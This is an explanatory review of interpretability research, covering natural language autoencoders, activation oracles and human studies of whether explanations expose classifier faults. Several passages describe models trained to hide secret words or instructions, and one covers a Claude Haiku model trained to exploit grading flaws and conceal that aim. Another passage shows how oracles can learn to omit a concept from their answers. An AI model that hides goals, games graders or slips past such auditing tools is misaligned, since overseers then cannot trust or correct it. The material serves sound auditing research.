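A good score may not require a description. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor for another model, Qwen3-8B, that received only the last 12 tokens of the original passage and no explanation. It explained 0.64 of the variance. A verbaliser that read the activations for those 12 tokens raised the figure to about 0.8, and its texts copied an average of 11 consecutive tokens from the passage. The standard verbaliser, which reads a single activation, copied fewer than three. Much of the usual score therefore reflects information about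 the passage, which the reader already has.

### When more training makes the texts less useful

Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether the texts help with questions an auditor might ask, such as when a passage of prose was written or what an essay author's native language is. Qwen was more accurate when given the verbaliser's texts than when given the passage itself, under nearly all of 32 ways of asking. The texts thus brought out information that was in Qwen's activations but missing from its answers. Claude Opus 4.8, a much more capable model, did far better than Qwen from the passages alone, so an auditor with access to such a model might not need the texts for this purpose.

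Results on all the tests improved quickly during the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning. After that, they got worse for the date of a passage and for the methods behind Qwen's answers to mathematics problems, even though reconstruction kept improving. The researchers suggest that the text has limited space and that training fills it with whatever helps reconstruction most, which is not always what an auditor wants to know. Someone who chose between two versions by their reconstruction scores could pick the less useful one.

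To reduce false statements, Bazzani and Mossing added a reward from a judge, a language model that compared the text with the passage and with likely continuations. The reward made the checkable statements substantially more accurate when they applied it only at the end of training. When they applied it throughout training, the texts became vague and hedged, so they had fewer errors but were no more informative. The judge ignored statements about the model's inner state because it could not check them, so the reward gives no direct reason to trust those statements more.

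One of their tests measured whether a hint changed the answer, which the prime-number experiment did not. Qwen answered multiple-choice questions that had a mark next to a wrong option. The researchers compared cases where the mark made Qwen switch from the correct answer to the marked option with cases where Qwen gave the same wrong answer with or without the mark. Scores on this test did not improve after the first 100 steps, and none of the changes to the method helped.

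Bazzani and Mossing suspect that activations contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. They cite a 2026 study by Karvonen, Ong and colleagues in which several methods of reading activations, including natural language autoencoders, were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. This is a demanding test of simulatability, since explanations are supposed to help with such predictions. So far, these methods seem better for suggesting what to investigate than for predicting what a model will do.

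### Activation oracles

A natural language autoencoder cannot be asked a question. An activation oracle can, because it is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, place the activations in the oracle's prompt at positions marked by a filler token. At each position, the oracle's own activations *h* become

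*h* + ‖*h*‖ × *v* / ‖*v*‖,

where *v* is the list of activations to be read. This rescales *v* to the length of *h* before adding it. With *h* = (3, 4) and *v* = (0, 20), the lengths are 5 and 20, and the result is (3, 9).

The researchers trained oracles on about a million examples, in which the oracle answered questions about another model's instructions, answered yes-or-no questions about texts, or predicted the words just before or after the point where the activations came from. An oracle has no bottleneck, so a person can inspect only its answer, and nothing links that answer to particular features.

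The main tests used models that other researchers had trained to keep a secret. Some gave hints about a hidden word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method of reading activations. On models that followed a secret instruction, the figures were 59 and 52 percent. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues later recovered the hidden word for most such models in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), by putting into words the difference between a model's activations and those of the model it was trained from.

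Karvonen and colleagues warn that oracles often guess wrongly and do not signal uncertainty. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that the published oracles for Qwen3 often gave answers too vague to be wrong, and confidently made up details when pressed. Many of their apparent successes could come from "text inversion", in which the oracle recovers the words near the activations and uses them to answer. In that case, the oracle adds nothing to what a person could learn by reading the text.

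The best response to this objection is a test whose answers are not in the text. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on facts about 100 invented people, then gave each model only a person's name and asked the oracle for details such as the person's favourite food. Oracles for the three open models were right about 14 percent of the time, compared with about 5 percent for an untrained reader, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 percent. Oracles can therefore read some information that is not in the text, but not reliably.

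Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, used better training questions and activations from several layers to make the oracles' answers less vague, with fewer invented details. They also found that some poor results came from how researchers had scored the answers. On one yes-or-no task, an oracle that nearly always answered "no" had an accuracy of 50 percent, but the strength of its preference for "no" still separated the "yes" cases from the "no" cases well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.83.

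For open questions, the researchers suggest asking several times and keeping only an answer that the oracle gives most of the time. On the hidden-word task, single answers were right 46.6 percent of the time. When the researchers required at least eight of ten answers to agree, 94.3 percent of the remaining answers were right, but only 19.4 percent of cases still had an answer. Requiring agreement helps filter out random guesses, but not errors that the oracle makes every time.

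### Learning not to report a concept

In July 2026, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, showed that training can produce such an error. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words (leaf, moon, wave, flag or book), then trained an oracle on the activations of each copy. One would expect an oracle to become especially good at reading the model it was trained on. Instead, it became worse at finding that model's own word. The effect was clearest for models that gave hints and had been trained only on the hidden-word task:

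| Oracle trained on activations from | Named the hidden word | Named it or something close |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A model hiding another word | 71% | 86% |
| The model hiding this word | 35% | 51% |

All the oracles were trained on the same questions and answers, and only the model supplying the activations differed. A simple classifier trained on the oracle's own activations could tell which of the five words was involved far more often than chance. When the researchers removed the effect of training from layers 18 to 23 of the oracle, the probability it gave to the word rose again. The oracle had therefore kept the information but learned to leave it out of its answer.

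A likely reason is that the hidden word left a trace in much of the training data but was never the answer to a training question, so an oracle could ignore this constant signal without doing worse in training. The experiments don't test this explanation directly, but they show that the failure depends on the oracle's training. When a model hid both "leaf" and "moon", an oracle trained on the "leaf" model gave a low probability to "leaf" and a much higher one to "moon", and the reverse held for an oracle trained on the "moon" model.

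The study covers one model and five words. For models trained to refuse questions about their word, all the oracles did worse and the differences between them were smaller. The classifier is not a practical replacement for the oracle, because the researchers had to specify which five words it should detect.

Other readers do not always develop such a blind spot. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in how AI systems are graded, and to hide that it did so. They started their verbaliser from this model and trained it on general text. Its texts still mentioned the hidden aim, and sometimes named the invented study from which the model had learned about the flaws. Another AI system could use these texts to identify the cause of the behaviour without seeing the training data. It could not do this reliably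 with sparse autoencoder features.

That success depended on the layer. Verbalisers trained on a later layer mentioned some of the individual flaws but not the general aim. If a verbaliser omits something, the model may still represent it in another layer, or in the same layer in a form the verbaliser has learned to ignore. Auditors could estimate how often this happens by training copies of a model to hide facts the auditors have chosen, then counting how many the verbaliser reports.

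## Do people notice when a classifier relies on the wrong features?

Even if an explanation shows a classifier's fault, somebody still has to notice it and recognise it as a fault. This was easy with the chest X-ray classifier, because the heatmaps highlighted printed letters. It is harder when the explanation is a set of example images and the fault is relying on something they share, such as the background. Researchers at TUD Dresden University of Technology ran two experiments on how people judge such sets.

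### People near railway tracks

Müller (2025), in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, showed 33 participants photographs of people near railway tracks, each supposedly classified by an AI system as dangerous or not dangerous. Participants first judged whether each decision was correct. They then saw five snippets from other photographs, which supposedly showed what the system had recognised, and rated from 0 to 100 how well it had performed. Müller did not use a real system, but chose the decisions and assembled the snippets by hand to control exactly how the snippets differed from the original photograph.

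The examples in this table are for a photograph of a person walking on the tracks, but the ratings are averages over all six kinds of scene.

| Type of set | What the five snippets show | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | People walking on tracks | 62.8 |
| Generalisation | People doing various things on tracks | 54.8 |
| Wrong action | People standing on tracks | 56.6 |
| Wrong position | People walking in various places | 39.9 |
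| Irrelevant | People in blue jeans | 31.9 |

Danger depends mainly on where a person is relative to the tracks. A system that groups people on the tracks together, whatever they are doing, seems to have learned this. Müller therefore expected generalisations to score as high as exact matches and higher than sets that all showed the same wrong action. Instead, they scored significantly lower than exact matches and about the same as the wrong-action sets.

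Participants may have overlooked the actions. Of their short descriptions of each set, 77 percent mentioned the position relative to the tracks and only 39 percent mentioned an action. However, some participants complained that the snippets differed too much from one another, and nobody complained that they matched the photograph too closely. Müller suggests that they may have thought the system was supposed to find the most similar images possible.

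Actions are also a debatable test, because they can affect the danger. Someone sitting on the tracks may take longer to get away than someone walking across them. Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, therefore included the background, a feature that should not matter at all. All their photographs came from a railway testing facility where the backgrounds differed only superficially. Fifty-nine people rated sets of five images. In each set, each of four features matched the original photograph either in all five images or in only two or three.

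| Feature | Same in all five images | Varied |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction the person faces | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| Action | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

A varied background should count in the system's favour, because the images are supposed to be ones the system treats as similar. Suppose half the photographs in the collection have the same background as the one being explained. If the system ignores the background, all five images will share it about 3 percent of the time, or (½)⁵, and two or three will share it 62.5 percent of the time. Five matching backgrounds are therefore strong evidence that the system uses the background, and such a system may fail elsewhere on the line.

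Participants did not rate sets with varied backgrounds higher, even though an instruction video had told all of them that overly similar example images raise doubts about whether a system will recognise other images. Sets with a repeated background scored 1.4 points higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. Forty of the 59 people rated the two kinds of set within five points of each other, 14 preferred the same background and five preferred a varied one. The split of 14 to 5 is only weak evidence that people like repetition, because a split at least this uneven would occur about 6 percent of the time if both preferences were equally common.

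People favoured a repeated background in some cases where the distance varied. This is worrying, because a system that had learned to use the background instead of the distance would produce sets like these. But the evidence comes from interactions between features, with p-values from 0.014 to 0.046 in an analysis with 31 possible effects, so the finding needs to be replicated.

Müller and Klausing suggest that participants may have answered an easier question than the one they were asked, by judging whether each feature matters for danger. They would then have ignored the background without considering whether the system was using it. We can't tell from the ratings, because they also reflected whether people agreed with the decision. In the first experiment, exact matches for a "dangerous" decision had an average rating of 90.8 when participants agreed with it and 40.7 when they disagreed.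 Someone could notice the repeated background and still give a high rating because the decision was right. It would help to ask people directly which features the system uses, and then whether it would work in a different place.

The experiment was easier than a real audit in one respect, because a real system would seldom repeat exactly the same background. It might show only rural or only sunny scenes, a pattern that is harder to spot. But the participants were novices from a university's participant pool, with average ages of 28 and 29 in the two experiments. Railway safety experts or AI engineers might have objected where they did not. Hand-made sets also cannot be used to estimate how often a real explanation method would reveal such a fault.

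### Predicting what real classifiers do

Müller and Klausing cite earlier studies as evidence that concept-based explanations help people detect biases. One is the study in which people sorted gulls and cancer cells with XNN, but they were not asked to find faults. Another, *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021), tested heatmaps instead of concepts, though it provides good evidence of when explanations help people understand a real classifier.

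Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 people online and had them guess which of two classes a classifier would predict. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's predictions, then guessed its output for seven new ones. Some also saw heatmaps while studying, but nobody saw them during the tests, because a heatmap can give away the prediction. Each person took part in only one condition. After screening, about 240 people remained in each task.

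In one task, the classifier distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. It misclassified half of the images shown, so recognising the animal did not help people predict its output. Another task used leaves from two plant families that untrained people find hard to tell apart. The last used kit foxes and red foxes, and the classifier again misclassified half of the images. The table shows average accuracy over the three tasks for two of the six heatmap methods.

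| Seen while studying | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Heatmap unrelated to the classifier | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |
| SmoothGrad heatmap | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |

Heatmaps helped with the huskies and the leaves, although Grad-CAM's gain on leaves was not significant. None of the six methods helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues, like Kumar and Ahuja, attribute this failure to heatmaps showing only which parts of an image a classifier uses. This is enough to reveal that a classifier relies on the snow around a dog, but not how it uses the ears to distinguish two kinds of fox. The methods were also less useful the more alike the highlighted regions looked in the two classes, which is consistent with this explanation. Concepts might provide the missing information, but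 the study did not test any.

The researchers also ran a standard faithfulness test on each method, removing the most strongly highlighted pixels and measuring how far the classifier's score fell. Where heatmaps helped people at all, some of the methods that did best on this test helped them least. Six methods are too few to show that faithfulness makes heatmaps less useful, but the test was clearly a poor way to choose a method for these tasks.

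### Finding a fault nobody has mentioned

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied a situation closer to an audit. They created flawed classifiers by adding a false cue, such as a text tag, stripes or a blurred background, to the training images of one class. They counted a classifier as flawed if adding the cue to images it had put in other classes moved more than 85 percent of them into the class trained with the cue.

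In their user study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, assessed classifiers of dog breeds. They rated from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend each for use. The researchers told one group about possible false cues and left the other group to find them. Some participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, and others saw the training images that had most influenced a prediction. A third set of participants saw results from TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept specified by the user. These are the median ratings:

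| Explanation | Sound classifier, no warning | Sound classifier, warning | Flawed classifier, no warning | Flawed classifier, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Only people who had both the warning and TCAV tended to reject the flawed classifier. Without a warning, all three kinds of explanation lowered its median rating from 4 to 3, and the paper marks these results as significant. But 3 is the midpoint of the scale and would not stop anyone from using the classifier. The influential training images also lowered the sound classifier's rating to 3, so they may just have made people more cautious. People who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV without a warning rated the sound classifier 4 and the flawed one 3. They may have sensed a difference, but medians on a five-point scale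 are too coarse to tell.

Like any fixed vocabulary, TCAV can test only for cues that somebody has thought of. When the researchers specified the cues in automated tests, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but struggled with the blurred background.

Heatmaps can also wrongly suggest that a classifier relies on a feature. For dog photographs with the tag, the researchers measured how similar each heatmap was to an ideal one that marked only the tag, with 1 meaning identical. SmoothGrad scored 0.76 for a classifier that relied on the tag and 0.73 for one that did not, so a bright tag in a heatmap is almost no evidence that the classifier uses it.

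*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some post-hoc explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues after all, and proposes a score for comparing how well different types of explanation do this. The score can show that an explanation contains information about a cue, but not that a person would notice it.

Heatmaps did help people notice the background in the husky task, but the background fills much of a photograph, unlike a small tag. Those people also saw many of the classifier's mistakes and needed a rule that would predict them, whereas participants in the study by Adebayo and colleagues had to decide for themselves that something was wrong. Auditors might therefore do better if they practised predicting a classifier's mistakes before deciding whether to approve it, though neither study tested this.

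### Training concepts to be understandable

Some researchers try to make the concepts themselves easier to understand. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) train a text classifier, ECO-Concept, whose only route to an answer is through 20 concepts that it learns without labels. Each concept gives every word in a text an attention value between 0 and 1. As with the auto-interp score, one model (GPT-4o) summarises the texts that activate a concept most, and another (GPT-4o-mini) uses only the summary to mark the matching words in other texts. The comprehensibility loss for a concept is the average over these texts of

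importance × sum over words of (attention − mark)²,

where importance measures how much the concept contributes to the classifier's decisions. In an invented example, a concept for a beer's appearance gives "golden", "foam" and "and" attention values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and GPT-4o-mini marks them 1, 1 and 0. The sum is 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.36 = 0.41. Lowering the attention to "and" to 0.1 reduces it to 0.06. If GPT-4o finds nothing in common, all the marks are 0, so training suppresses the concept.

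The classifier was about as accurate as ordinary ones. In a test with 24 people, the explanations raised participants' accuracy at predicting its outputs from 80.8 to 98.3 percent for beer reviews and from 70.8 to 86.7 percent for news articles. But participants saw the explanation of the text they were judging, including how much each concept contributed to each class, so they could largely read off the answer. Colin and colleagues hid explanations during testing to prevent this. The 24 participants had also already judged the texts once without help.

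The comprehensibility loss may contribute little to the gain. Cockatiel, a post-hoc method without such a loss, raised accuracy to 96.7 and 83.3 percent. With three people judging each of 20 texts per task, these results differ from Sun and colleagues' by one answer out of 60 for beer and two for news. Sun and colleagues also compared versions of their classifier with and without the loss. They found that the loss generally improved automated measures of how clear and consistent the concepts were, but they did not repeat the prediction test with people for this comparison.

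A separate test gives better evidence that people understood the concepts. Participants saw four highlighted texts and had to pick the one that did not belong to the same concept as the other three. With ECO-Concept's concepts, they were right 70 to 90 percent of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 25 percent for guessing. They did better with ECO-Concept than with any of the three other methods on all seven datasets.

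ECO-Concept's loss could be harmful in a post-hoc explanation network, where it would remove an obscure concept from the explanation while the decision network went on using it. ECO-Concept is not a post-hoc explanation, so its classifier stops using an obscure concept when training suppresses it.

*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026), a method for explaining image classifiers that are already trained, has a similar problem. In its user study, 58 people saw an image with one concept highlighted and chose the matching concept from five candidates for the same class. They were right 72.1 percent of the time with ConEx, compared with 58.5 and 34.3 percent for two earlier methods and 20 percent for guessing. This shows that people can recognise the concepts, but the study did not test whether they can predict the classifier's output or find a fault in it.

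ConEx may even make some faults harder to find. GPT-4o first proposes visual attributes for each class, such as "floppy ears" for a golden retriever. ConEx then discards attributes that appear in too few images or cover too little of the object. If a classifier recognised wolves by the snow, the explanation would probably still consist of ears and fur. Elisha and colleagues suggest that using such concepts may reduce the influence of false cues, but any reduction would be in the explanation, because ConEx does not change the classifier.

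### Language models in place of participants

Colin and colleagues say their tests with people cost about $50 per method and task. Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) use language models as the participants instead in *ConSim*. They ran 24,560 combinations of datasets, classifiers, explanation methods and other settings with GPT-4o-mini for about $7.

The language model first receives a description of the task and, in some versions, a list of the concepts that matter most for each class. In most versions it then receives example texts with the classifier's predictions, sometimes with an explanation of each prediction. Finally, it predicts the classifier's output for new texts without explanations. The score is the share it gets right. Scores from different tasks are not comparable, so the researchers rank the explanation methods by how often each beats the others under the same conditions.

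Non-negative matrix factorisation, which breaks activations into parts that can only be added together, ranked first overall. Sparse autoencoders tied for second with another method, and two methods did worse than giving no explanation. On a smaller set of tests, GPT-4o-mini and two versions of Gemini 1.5 produced nearly the same ranking.

However, explanations made no significant difference when GPT-4o-mini saw the real class names, apparently because it could classify the texts without the concepts. When the researchers replaced names such as "Surgeon" with "Class_0", explanations clearly helped. But a concept with words like "hospital" and "operation" may help mainly by revealing that Class_0 means "surgeon", which lets GPT-4o-mini classify the texts itself. As in the gull study, scoring only the texts the classifier got wrong would be more informative. This matters even more for today's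 stronger models, which would probably solve more of these tasks unaided.

Poché and colleagues acknowledge that there is no proof that people would produce the same ranking. Agreement between the three language models doesn't establish this, because the models were trained on similar text and may share the same biases. Sun and colleagues checked their use of language models by asking people how much they agreed with the summaries and the marked words. The average ratings were between 4.1 and 4.7 out of 5. But agreeing with a reasonable summary is easier than arriving at the same one independently.

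To show that language models can fairly substitute for people, researchers would have to give both the same items with the same explanations. Models and people should rank the methods similarly, gain about as much from each explanation and make mistakes on the same items. For example, a good substitute for the participants in Colin and colleagues' study would benefit from heatmaps of huskies but not of foxes. It would also have more trouble using long lists of concepts than short ones, as people did in the study by Ramaswamy and colleagues.

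A language model used in place of human participants also has to miss the problems that people miss. In the railway experiment, a model that lowered its rating whenever the background was repeated would be better than most participants at auditing the classifier, but a poor substitute for them. Researchers would need new human studies to compare language models with people, because the models' training data may include the published results.
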